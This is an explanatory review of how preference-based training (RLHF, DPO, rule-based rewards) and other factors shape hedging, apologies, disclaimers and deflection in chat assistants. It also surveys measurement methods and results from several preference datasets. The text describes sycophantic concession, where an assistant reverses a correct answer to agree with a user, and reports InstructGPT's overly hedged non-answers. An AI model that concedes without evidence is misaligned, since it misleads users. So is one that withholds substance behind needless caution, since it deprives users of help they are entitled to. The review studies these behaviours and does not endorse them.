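# How training on human ratings shapes apologetic, conciliatory and hedged language in chat assistants

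## What counts as hedging, apology and conciliation, and how does rating-based training work?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further, partly on people's judgements of which of two answers to the same request is better. Training on these judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People react to an answer's wording as well as its facts, so RLHF can change how often an assistant qualifies a claim, apologises or softens a disagreement.

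Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice left out overnight is safe to eat. The assistant can answer plainly, "No, throw it away." It can hedge, "I'm not certain, but I'd throw it away." It can deflect, "That depends on how much risk you're comfortable with." Or it can apologise, "I'm sorry, but I can't give advice about food safety." The first two answers give the same advice with different degrees of confidence, while the last two give no advice. Counting the last three together as "cautious" would group the hedge with two answers that don't tell the user what to do with the rice.

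### The kinds of phrasing

A hedge, or weakener, lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim. A strengthener, such as "I'm certain that", raises it. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the concept of hedging to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that belonging to a category is a matter of degree and that hedges make the category's boundary more or less fuzzy. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) adds a distinction that Prince and colleagues drew in 1982. Some hedges make the content less precise ("the rice is sort of spoiled"), while others, which they called shields, keep the content the same but reduce the speaker's commitment to it ("I think the rice is spoiled"). People also hedge out of politeness when they have no doubt about the fact. So even in people, a hedge is weak evidence of uncertainty,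 and in language models hedges don't reliably match internal confidence.

Readers tend to interpret several kinds of phrase, including hedges, as caution or niceness. The examples below continue the rice conversation.

| Kind of phrase | Example | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge about a fact | "It has probably gone off." | It stays, with less commitment |
| Disclaimer | "I'm not a doctor." | It stays; the phrase concerns the assistant's standing |
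| Deflection on a contested topic | "There are many views on food waste," when the user asks whether binning food is wrong | It never comes |
| Apology for an error | "Sorry, I misread that as uncooked rice." | It changes, because the first one was wrong |
| Apology that opens a refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | The assistant withholds it |
| Concession under challenge | "You're right, it's probably fine," after the user says they always eat it | It changes, though nobody has produced new evidence |
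| Soothing language | "It makes sense that you're worried." | Nothing |

Conciliatory phrasing is language meant to reduce friction with the user by apologising, conceding a point, acknowledging feelings or softening disagreement. The term works as a name for the category, but counting all of these together as one measure is close to useless because they vary independently of each other and of hedging.

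Different kinds of disclaimer can appear at very different rates. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models about 19 mental-health cases and collected 35,055 answers. Of these, 85% advised seeing a professional, but only 11% said that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to advise. Twenty-one models included that statement in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%. When the question came from a patient or caregiver, 95% of answers recommended a professional, compared with 66% when a clinician described the same case. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that medical disclaimers fell from 26.3% of language-model answers in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Because models can differ as widely as Flathers and colleagues found, any such average depends heavily on which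 models it includes.

Deflection on contested topics has little to do with doubt about facts. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants and counted any answer that took no position, even a polite one, as a refusal. On abortion, Google's Gemma declined to take a side with every user, while OpenAI's GPT took the user's side. Asked about pineapple on pizza, all six agreed with whatever the user had said. Since the same systems can take sides, the silence on abortion is a policy. Deflections can also sound sympathetic. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) records replies to unpopular opinions from Reddit that combine phrases like "I hear you" with "it's a complex issue" and give no verdict.

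The best evidence for measuring apology, hedging and conciliation separately comes from refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and coded apologies, hedges, expressions of empathy and remarks about the model's own role as separate features. No model hedged in a refusal. Apologies appeared in 14% of refusals from Qwen3-8B and 61% from the larger Qwen3-32B. In models from OpenAI and Anthropic, they fell from over 90% of refusals in early 2024 to between 0 and 4% in early 2026. A general index of cautious language would record that fall as a sharp drop in caution, even though the models had only stopped opening their refusals with a stock apology.

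Assistants also say "I'm sorry" to admit a mistake, and simple word lists can't distinguish this from a refusal. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly separates 35 markers of refusal, including "I'm sorry", from 52 markers of not knowing, such as "unclear" and "no evidence". An assistant apologising for an arithmetic error would still match the refusal list.

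Concessions and soothing language are the easiest pair to confuse because both sound agreeable. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, and only a concession can be sycophantic. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, give the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. One reply acknowledges why the user likes it, then says it has important flaws. Another acknowledges the same thing but calls the poem excellent, and only this second reply concedes. They also took human comments from a Reddit forum that told the original poster they were in the wrong, and had a model rewrite them to engage more warmly with the poster's view. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet they scored as more sycophantic on common measures of "social sycophancy".

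### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows one such model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. A model with assistant training answers in two sentences and stops.

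*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. Working at OpenAI, the researchers turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT in stages.

The first step was fine-tuning on example answers. About 40 contractors wrote the answers, and researchers used a set of about 13,000 prompts to train GPT-3 to imitate them word by word. The model picks up whatever style the examples have.

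Next, contractors compared answers that the models had produced. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, with a record of which answer in each pair the contractor ranked higher. These records are called preference data. They are noisy, as two contractors looking at the same pair agreed about 73% of the time.

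The researchers then trained a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Raters prefer A 50% of the time when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 95% when it leads by three. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs.

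The formula uses which answer raters chose, but not why they chose it. Suppose raters see minimal pairs (two answers with the same content that differ in one feature of phrasing) and choose the hedged version 55% of the time. The reward model would learn a bonus of about 0.2 points for the hedge, whether the raters valued honesty, enjoyed the politeness or were following an instruction. The formula also assumes one scale for all raters, so it averages away their disagreements about hedges.

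In the last stage the model in training answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drift holds it back. Leaving aside an extra term that Ouyang and colleagues added to protect performance on other tasks, the quantity that training maximises is, on average over answers,

r(x, y) − λ · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

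where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave it. The logarithm grows as an answer becomes more probable than it was at the start, so the model pays for moving away from its old behaviour. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for people's judgement, and a model free to chase its scores will find answers that score well and read badly. A small λ means a loose leash. Its inverse, 1/λ, measures optimisation pressure, written β, and the higher that pressure the further a slight preference for some phrase can carry. (Ouyang and colleagues use the letter β for the penalty weight itself, which runs the opposite way.) Their starting model was the one already fine-tuned on example answers, though mathematical treatments often call whatever RLHF starts from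 the base model.

Lambert explains that fine-tuning on examples corrects a model one word at a time, whereas RLHF scores the whole answer and also shows the model what to avoid. This makes RLHF good for teaching tone. In his example, a user is panicking about tomorrow's presentation. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warm one calls the panic a normal reaction and then gives much the same advice. Lambert credits RLHF with the warmth that people now expect from assistants.

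Many developers have since changed parts of the training process. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces r(A) with λ · log(π(A)/π₀(A)), so an answer's score measures how much more probable training has made it. Developers also use AI raters in place of people. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI system in which a language model checks each answer against short yes-or-no statements, such as whether it contains a brief apology or judgemental language. The system adds the weighted results to the reward. People hand-labelled only 518 answers, to tune the checker.

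### Where else the phrasing comes from

Human ratings are one of several causes of apologetic, conciliatory and hedged language in chat assistants. The earliest is the human writing used to train the base model. People often hedge and apologise, so the model can do both before anyone rates its answers.

Example answers can also teach a model to apologize. The preparation rules in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) require every safety-training answer to a harmful request to begin with a refusal statement, and both sample statements are apologies. The editor must move the refusal to the front if it appears elsewhere in the answer, or write one if it is missing. A model that imitates these answers will open its refusals with "I'm sorry" even if no one ever preferred that wording to another.

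Written instructions to raters blur the line further, because their effects on the preference data look like the raters' own taste. Under a simplified rule that Mu and colleagues give as an example, a refusal with a short apology gets the top mark, 7, and loses a point for each flaw. A rule of this kind may have caused some of InstructGPT's hedging. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the unknowns. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would most likely explode. They had told their contractors to reward "epistemic humility" and suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedges as a result. Their suspicion is plausible, but they did not test it by training a second model under different instructions.

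Finally, developers can shape an assistant's language through the system prompt, a text they place before the conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has separate instructions for several of the kinds in the table. Claude should keep disclaimers brief, and on legal or financial questions note that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser. It may decline to share opinions on contested political topics. It should own its mistakes without "excessive apology", and it can validate a person's emotions without validating false beliefs. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the lines on brief disclaimers and excessive apology were among the changes that arrived with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. After questioning the model, Willison also concluded that Anthropic publishes only part of the full prompt. Edits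 like these can change an assistant's manner from one day to the next without any new ratings.

For these reasons, it is hard to tell from a finished assistant what caused its behaviour. Raters' tastes, new example answers or a rewritten rule could explain why apologies nearly disappeared from refusals, and Li and colleagues leave open whether anyone intended the change. Flathers and colleagues sent their questions without a system prompt, which rules out one possible cause of the disclaimers they counted but does not separate the others. As Timoneda points out, developers disclose only part of the process, so an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour. To attribute a habit of speech to ratings, researchers need to compare the same model before and after it is trained on them, or change the ratings and hold everything else fixed.

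## How is such phrasing measured?

To compare a model before and after training on ratings, researchers have to measure apologies and hedges across thousands of answers. They can search for phrases from a word list, have a language model judge which of two answers shows more of a trait, or use software to look for differences they didn't specify in advance. Each method measures something slightly different from the trait it is meant to capture.

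### Word lists

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, built a list of hedges and strengtheners from phrases that models produce. They collected about 125,000 answers by putting 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, using 49 prompts, most of which asked the model to express how certain it was. They read answers, noted the hedges and strengtheners, and wrote search patterns to find them automatically. Then they checked 100 randomly chosen coded phrases by hand and repeated the whole process. After six rounds, the patterns were over 90% accurate, and the list held 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges.

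The repeated checks matter because some phrases contain others. "Completely certain" is one of the twenty most common strengtheners on the list and "not completely certain" is one of the twenty most common hedges, so a careless search would count the second phrase as both. The method takes work, but anyone can rerun the patterns and see exactly which words produced the count.

The accuracy figure is imprecise: if 90 phrases out of 100 are correct, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. Checking only phrases that the patterns picked out can also reveal false alarms but not hedges that the patterns missed. Because models rarely expressed any certainty unprompted, the list includes phrases like "certainty level: high", which few people would see in an ordinary chat. Zhou and colleagues warn that other researchers may need to adapt the list to different material.

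Some phrases counted as hedges may not be hedges. The second most common, "I cannot provide a definitive answer", is a deflection if no answer follows. "Seems unlikely" may refer to an option the model rules out before confidently stating its answer. Zhou and colleagues labelled a middle group separately, as weakened strengtheners. When they showed 25 people an answer beginning "I'm fairly certain it's", 64% would have relied on it, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's". A list with only two categories has to put such phrases in one or the other.

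*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) shows that even the clear cases cover several different things. "I'm certain it's Paris" states the speaker's confidence. "I know it's Paris" presupposes that the claim is true, since nobody can know something false. "Wikipedia says it's Paris" points to a source, which can strengthen or weaken a claim. The researchers added 50 such phrases to trivia questions for GPT-3, which answered 47% correctly on average when the phrase was a hedge and 40% when it was a strengthener. Verbs like "know" and "realize" drove the gap, which a single total for strengtheners would have hidden.

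Linguists have long treated apologies and hedges as markers of politeness. *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (2013) describes a tool for analysing requests on Wikipedia. The tool parses each sentence to find which words depend on which, then matches patterns in the parse and looks words up in specialised lists. Parsing lets it use a word's position, for example to pick out the "please" in "Could you please". *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) applies the same technique to online comments and treats "you" or "your" at the start of a sentence as a sign of rudeness, as in "Your sources don't matter".

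These tools have separate markers for apologies and hedges, which research on chat assistants needs, but they were designed for human conversation. "Sorry to bother you" softens a request, which an assistant's apology rarely does, so the label "polite" may not apply. Using a list of uncertainty markers could also lead to a polite hedge like "Would it be at all possible" being counted as uncertainty.

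Any word list can miscount hedges and apologies, because the same word can have different meanings. "May" is a hedge in "this may be out of date" and a permission in "you may park here". In "ibuprofen may cause stomach pain", it states the established fact that some people get stomach pain and others don't. "Sorry" can express sympathy as well as apology, and parsing does little to separate the two, because "I'm sorry for your loss" and "I'm sorry for the mistake" have the same grammar.

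### AI annotators

In principle, a language model can use context to tell sympathy from apology. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit based on this idea. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, an AI annotator picks the answer that shows a given trait more, or reports that both or neither show it. Choosing between two answers is easier than scoring every answer consistently across a dataset. In most of the paper's experiments, the annotator was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The toolkit then checks how often the annotator's pick matches the human rater's. To study a particular model instead of the raters, it replaces the rater's choice with a rule that always picks that model's answer.

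The toolkit's 40 standard traits don't include apology. The closest are "is more polite", "has a more avoidant tone" and "acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more". Users can add their own traits. Suppose a researcher adds "apologises more" and runs the toolkit on 1,000 pairs of answers. The annotator finds that 400 pairs differ in apology, and the human rater preferred the more apologetic answer in 160 of those.

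The first quantity is relevance, the share of pairs in which the trait separates the two answers. Here it is 400/1,000 = 0.4.

The second is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of how far two judges agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is 160/400 = 0.4. Chance agreement is 0.5, because the toolkit shows the annotator the answers in random order, so an annotator that always picked the first one would match the rater half the time. That gives κ = (0.4 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −0.2.

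Findeis and colleagues multiply the two to get what they call strength:

strength = κ × relevance = −0.2 × 0.4 = −0.08

Strength runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that raters tended to choose the less apologetic answer. With chance fixed at 0.5, strength is the number of pairs in which the rater chose the more apologetic answer, minus the number in which the rater chose the less apologetic one, divided by the total number of pairs. If those counts are 160 and 240 out of 1,000 pairs, strength is (160 − 240)/1,000 = −0.08. Very different sets of 1,000 pairs can therefore give the same strength.

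| Pairs that differ in apology | Rater chose the more apologetic answer | κ | Relevance | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 460 | −0.08 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| 400 | 160 | −0.20 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| 80 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

In the top row, apologies vary in every pair, but raters are almost indifferent to them. In the bottom row, raters reject the apology every time, but few pairs differ in this way. Weighting by relevance is still a sensible default, because otherwise rare traits displace common ones at the top of the ranking. Only 70 of 10,000 pairs in one dataset differed in offensiveness, yet that trait would have ranked first by kappa alone, at 0.74. Its strength was 0.005. For studying one particular phrase, kappa and relevance are more useful separately.

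Whether a result is statistically significant also depends on the amount of data. Raters choosing at random would pick the more apologetic answer in about 200 of the 400 pairs, and a result as low as 160 would be very unlikely. With the same proportion in a quarter of the data, 40 out of 100, the strength would still be −0.08, but the result would no longer pass the toolkit's significance test, which uses a stricter threshold when it tests 40 traits at once.

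To check the annotator, two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs for ten traits without seeing its picks. When the humans and the annotator both thought a trait applied, they chose the same answer 88% of the time on average. They agreed on whether a trait applied 80% of the time. The two researchers also had trouble agreeing with each other on whether politeness or confidence was relevant to a pair. Their kappa was only about 0.1 for these traits, though kappa also tends to be low for traits that are very common or very rare. This is a problem for the strength metric, since relevance is half of it.

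Changing the annotator can reverse a result. Findeis and colleagues compared ten models against GPT-4o, then repeated the comparison with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's politeness score went from +0.47 to −0.22, and GPT-5.1 Chat's score for "makes more confident statements" went from −0.12 to +0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for bold and italic text, which takes no interpretation to spot, was +0.71 under both judges.

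These are among the largest disagreements between the two annotators. Where both found a significant effect, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time. Favouritism towards a developer's own models can't be the main explanation for the disagreement about politeness, because Claude Haiku gave all ten models lower values than Gemini Flash did, including Anthropic's own. The two annotators seem to apply different definitions of "polite". Findeis and colleagues recommend confirming any difference between model families with a second annotator from another developer.

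### Discovery without a preset list

An AI annotator only looks for traits that someone has already named. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead uses software to find traits in the preference data.

One method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's captures how the two differ, but not in a form a person can read. The method therefore trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few features. The network has 32 features and uses about four of them for a typical pair, which pushes each feature towards one recurring kind of difference. A feature's value is positive when the first answer has more of it and negative when the second does.

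To name each feature, Movva and colleagues have a language model read five pairs of answers in which the feature is strongly active and propose a short description. They collect five candidate descriptions this way. For each candidate, another model goes through 300 new pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers keep the candidate with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

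Finally, they relate each feature to the raters' choices with a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here σ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula, z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The coefficient β estimates how raters' choices shift with the feature for a given length difference. If β is −0.4 and a rater would otherwise be equally likely to choose either answer, raising the feature by one standard deviation would cut the first answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 40%.

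The features capture much of what raters respond to. On average, they achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over random guessing. Some raters had also explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active for that pair of answers, compared with 33% for four features picked at random. But on HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, the features achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement, so they missed most of what it could predict there.

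The bigger problem for research on apologies and hedges is that features combine whatever tends to vary together in the data. One feature in HH-RLHF covers answers that give "apologies, refusals, or pleasantries instead of substantive content". Another combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting. If raters dislike answers with that second feature, they may dislike hedges, or they may just want an answer. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which describes a similar toolkit, reports a comparable mixture for xAI's Grok 4, where one item covers discussion of the model's reasoning, assumptions, potential errors and persona. A light hedge may not register at all, since one "perhaps" probably barely changes the embedding of a long answer.

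The absence of an apology feature is therefore weak evidence that raters don't care about apologies. A second autoencoder might also divide the data differently. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can function alike without reproducing the same features. Movva and colleagues treat their descriptions as a starting point for closer study. To compare datasets, they had an AI judge apply a fixed set of descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each. The method seems best used to suggest traits that nobody had thought of, which an annotator can then measure under a precise definition.

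### Length, language and missing contrasts

A longer answer is more likely to contain any given kind of phrase. Suppose a model hedges once per 100 words on average, at random points. A 100-word answer would contain at least one hedge 63% of the time, and a 300-word answer 95% of the time. Raters often prefer longer answers, so a simple count of hedges could make it look as if they like hedging when they only like length.

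Dividing counts by the number of words helps with hedges but distorts apologies. An apology usually comes once, at the start, so the same "I'm sorry" would count three times as much in a 100-word answer as in a 300-word one. For apologies, it is better to record whether the answer contains one. Movva and colleagues' regression adjusts for length directly, but the strength metric does not. Even the regression can't fully isolate the effect of a hedge, because when two answers are equally long, the one with more hedging has less room for content.

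Methods that compare pairs of answers also need the two answers to differ in the feature being measured. If both answers always open with an apology, the apology's relevance is zero, however much raters dislike it. Movva and colleagues use the term "measurable preferences" for the features that do vary in a dataset. The results depend on how the developers generated the answers as well as on who rated them.

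Most of this work is in English. Zhou and colleagues built their word list from English answers, Movva and colleagues removed prompts in other languages, and Findeis and colleagues used English prompts for their model comparisons. Translating a word list would not be enough to measure such phrasing in another language, because languages differ in which functions a single word can serve. The Japanese word "sumimasen", for example, can be an apology, a thank-you or a way to get a waiter's attention.

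### Why a count of hedges says nothing about calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident an answer sounds and how often such answers are right. A count of hedges measures only the confidence. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions, get 70 right and hedge 30 times. The first hedges exactly the 30 answers it gets wrong, so its unhedged answers are always right. The second hedges at random, so about 21 of its hedges fall on right answers and 9 on wrong ones, and only about 70% of its unhedged answers are right. Both have a hedge rate of 30%, but only the first assistant's hedges help a user identify which answers to check.

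Researchers therefore have to check whether the answers are correct as well as count the phrases. When Zhou and colleagues did this for the answers behind their word list, 53% of those with strengtheners were correct, compared with 32% of those with hedges. Guessing would have scored 25%. The hedges did carry some information, but almost half of the confident-sounding answers were wrong.

If training removes half of an assistant's hedges, calibration improves if the answers that lost their hedges were right and worsens if they were wrong. Preference data often can't show which happened, because it records the answer a rater chose but not whether either answer was true. Movva and colleagues also filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so their findings on expressions of uncertainty show what raters prefer but not whether the uncertainty was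 justified.

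## Which of these phrasings do human raters reward?

Raters usually prefer an answer to a non-answer. They also prefer plain statements, with neither a hedge nor a strengthener, to hedged ones, though by a much smaller margin. Their reactions to neutrality, politeness and refusals vary by dataset.

Two early findings about hedges seem to contradict each other. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT could "overly hedge", and suspected this was because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. Asked a simple question, the model sometimes replied that there was no single answer and listed several, even when the context made one fairly clear. When asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin, it listed several possible results and put the one the researchers thought most likely, "completely obliterating it", last.

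Two years later, Zhou and colleagues found the opposite tendency. They searched for the phrases on their word list in four public preference datasets: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and summarisation feedback, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Since every pair contributes one text to each group, a text with a hedge won about 47% of the time. Strengtheners didn't help either, appearing in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, a win rate of about 48%.

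Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. The second claim is well supported, but the first is less clear. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and they chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. These equal margins suggest that hedged and strengthened texts should roughly tie, yet raters chose hedged texts 8% less often than strengthened ones. That last figure probably rests on the fewest pairs, because if the two kinds of phrase occur independently, only about 3 pairs in 1,000 would compare them. The safer reading is that raters mildly prefer plain statements to either.

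The findings of 2022 and 2024 also conflict less than they seem to. Ouyang and colleagues chose their prompts to illustrate the fault and didn't count how often it occurred, so they showed that InstructGPT could hedge too much but not that it usually did. The comparisons used to train InstructGPT aren't among the four datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched. Those datasets are also mixed. In a summary, a hedge may only report the original writer's doubt, and the word "Synthetic" in one title suggests that some of the preferences may not be human.

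### Results from newer datasets

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets separately, which shows differences that a pooled average would hide. Besides HH-RLHF, the datasets include Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and PRISM, in which people from many backgrounds discussed values and controversial topics with 21 different models. Community Alignment also consists of conversations about values, and PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety. The Reddit data consist of comments written by people rather than assistants. Movva and colleagues counted a comment as preferred if it had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as its rival.

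Each result is the difference in win rate between answers of equal length. A figure of −14 means the answer with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other answer 57%.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
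| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's circumstances | +1 | 12% |
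| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |

These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features caused the choices. Still, no dataset in the table, with the partial exception of PRISM, shows raters rewarding an answer for being noncommittal.

PRISM's raters marked assistants down for refusing to give an opinion and, less severely, for giving a definitive one. Movva and colleagues interpret this as a wish for engagement with "the right amount of balance". That seems right about tone, but the evidence for balance itself is weaker, because failing to present both sides' arguments made no difference to the win rate. Two other features have almost the same description but opposite effects. Avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone lowered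 the win rate by 8 points, while avoiding first-person opinions in a neutral, impersonal tone raised it by 5. Descriptions this short clearly leave something out, so any one of them is weak evidence.

Findeis and colleagues applied their AI annotator to 10,000 English conversations that Chatbot Arena collected between June and August 2024. On their strength scale, raters favored more confident statements (+0.10) and disfavored an avoidant tone (−0.07), admitting limits or uncertainty (−0.05) and refusing to answer (−0.05). These preferences were all weaker than those for structured formatting (+0.17) and verbosity (+0.16).

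The two sets of Arena results look very different in size mostly because they use different units. Strength accounts for how many pairs differ in a trait, so its closest equivalent is the change in win rate multiplied by the share of pairs that differ. For refusals, this gives −0.31 × 0.16, or about −0.05, the same as Findeis and colleagues found. For cautious framing, it gives −0.21 × 0.22, also about −0.05, which is close to their scores for an avoidant tone and for admitting limits. This agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of method, but it isn't independent evidence about raters because the two teams drew on overlapping collections of votes.

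### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation is that the penalty depends on **the kind of hedge**. The features with large penalties mostly describe answers in which caution replaces the content. When the content stays, the penalty shrinks or disappears. On Arena, the penalty was 21 points for noncommittal framing but only 4 for opening with caveats or a clarifying question. In Community Alignment, answers that depended on the user's circumstances did about as well as definitive recommendations. Answers containing the literal hedges that Zhou and colleagues counted won 47% of the time, a gap of about 6 points on the table's scale. The gap was 14 points for the HH-RLHF feature that mixes uncertainty with deflection.

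PKU-SafeRLHF is the dataset that comes closest to separating tentative wording from hedging or refusing to answer. Raters tended to prefer a definitive answer to one that hedged or refused. On a separate feature that contrasts tentative wording with direct, assertive statements, tentative answers gained 3 points. That gain is probably noise, because nine of the dataset's 16 features had effects of 8 points or more, yet only seven predicted choices reliably. Still, there is no sign that raters penalized tentative wording.

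PRISM's raters seem to dislike disclaimers about being an AI. Answers that didn't mention being an AI or language model gained 8 points, and answers without the phrase "As an AI" gained 5. On Arena, answers saying that the model was an AI with no experiences or opinions lost about 3 points, too little to mean much.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but produced the answers differently. PRISM sampled each answer independently from one of its 21 models, so the answers in a pair often differed in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with "diverse values", and these differed in substance, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. None of the features that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment concerns refusing or pleading ignorance,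 but raters can't reject such answers if they aren't shown any.

PRISM's participants ranked four answers at a time, but Movva and colleagues used only the best and worst of each four to estimate preferences. This probably makes PRISM's effects look larger than they would in a typical pair.

The phrasing people prefer may depend on the topic, with confidence wanted about facts and restraint about opinions. PRISM offers some support for this. Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM's raters, like Arena's, favoured more confident statements, while Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's raters marked down definitive opinions. Both can be true if a rater wants to hear plainly what a law on abortion says but doesn't want the assistant to say which side is right. PRISM's raters rewarded substantive information on abortion, by 11 points, and neutral discussion of religion, by 9. On Reddit, where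 people often ask for advice, the unqualified answer won more votes.

These datasets don't allow a proper comparison of factual and contested questions under the same conditions. Movva and colleagues' filtered data contains few factual questions. Findeis and colleagues kept factual questions, but in their Arena data the answers that the annotator judged more confident also tended to be the ones it judged more accurate, so some of the apparent reward for confidence could be a reward for accuracy. They warn that the annotator's own biases may exaggerate the link between the two.

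**Instructions to raters.** Ouyang and colleagues proposed this explanation, and their own guidelines show how instructions can lead raters to favour or penalise hedging. Contractors labelling the training data had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but the researchers reversed that order for the final evaluations. The evaluation guidelines also include a question with a false premise, "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?", and tell raters that an answer should reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear".

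PRISM and Community Alignment used the same instructions, so instructions can't explain the difference between them. Instructions may explain more about InstructGPT, but testing this would require giving the same pairs of answers to two groups of raters with different guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how instructions affect the data.

Refusals show the sharpest reversal between groups of raters. Arena's voters penalized them by 31 points, whereas HH-RLHF's raters penalized engaging with violent or illegal requests by 14 points, and PKU-SafeRLHF's raters penalized fulfilling harmful requests by 34. Anyone can vote on Arena, and when Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs with the clearest refusals, the winning answer was often sexual or otherwise unsafe. Part of the 21-point penalty for cautious framing may reflect the same preference, since disclaimers are common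 in answers to risky requests.

Expertise seems to matter less. In the MultiPref dataset, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged each of 10,000 conversations. Findeis and colleagues found that the experts had the same preferences as the non-experts but held them more weakly. Verbosity, for example, scored 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgements and 0.37 in both non-expert sets. Neither confidence nor admitting limits is among the five traits on which the judges differed most. The fifth of those traits varied by 0.06, so the judges can't have differed by much more than that on confidence or admitting limits. Experts could still be indifferent to admitted limits, though, because that trait scored only −0.05 on Arena, and a change from −0.05 to zero is smaller than 0.06.

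### Apologies and other courtesies

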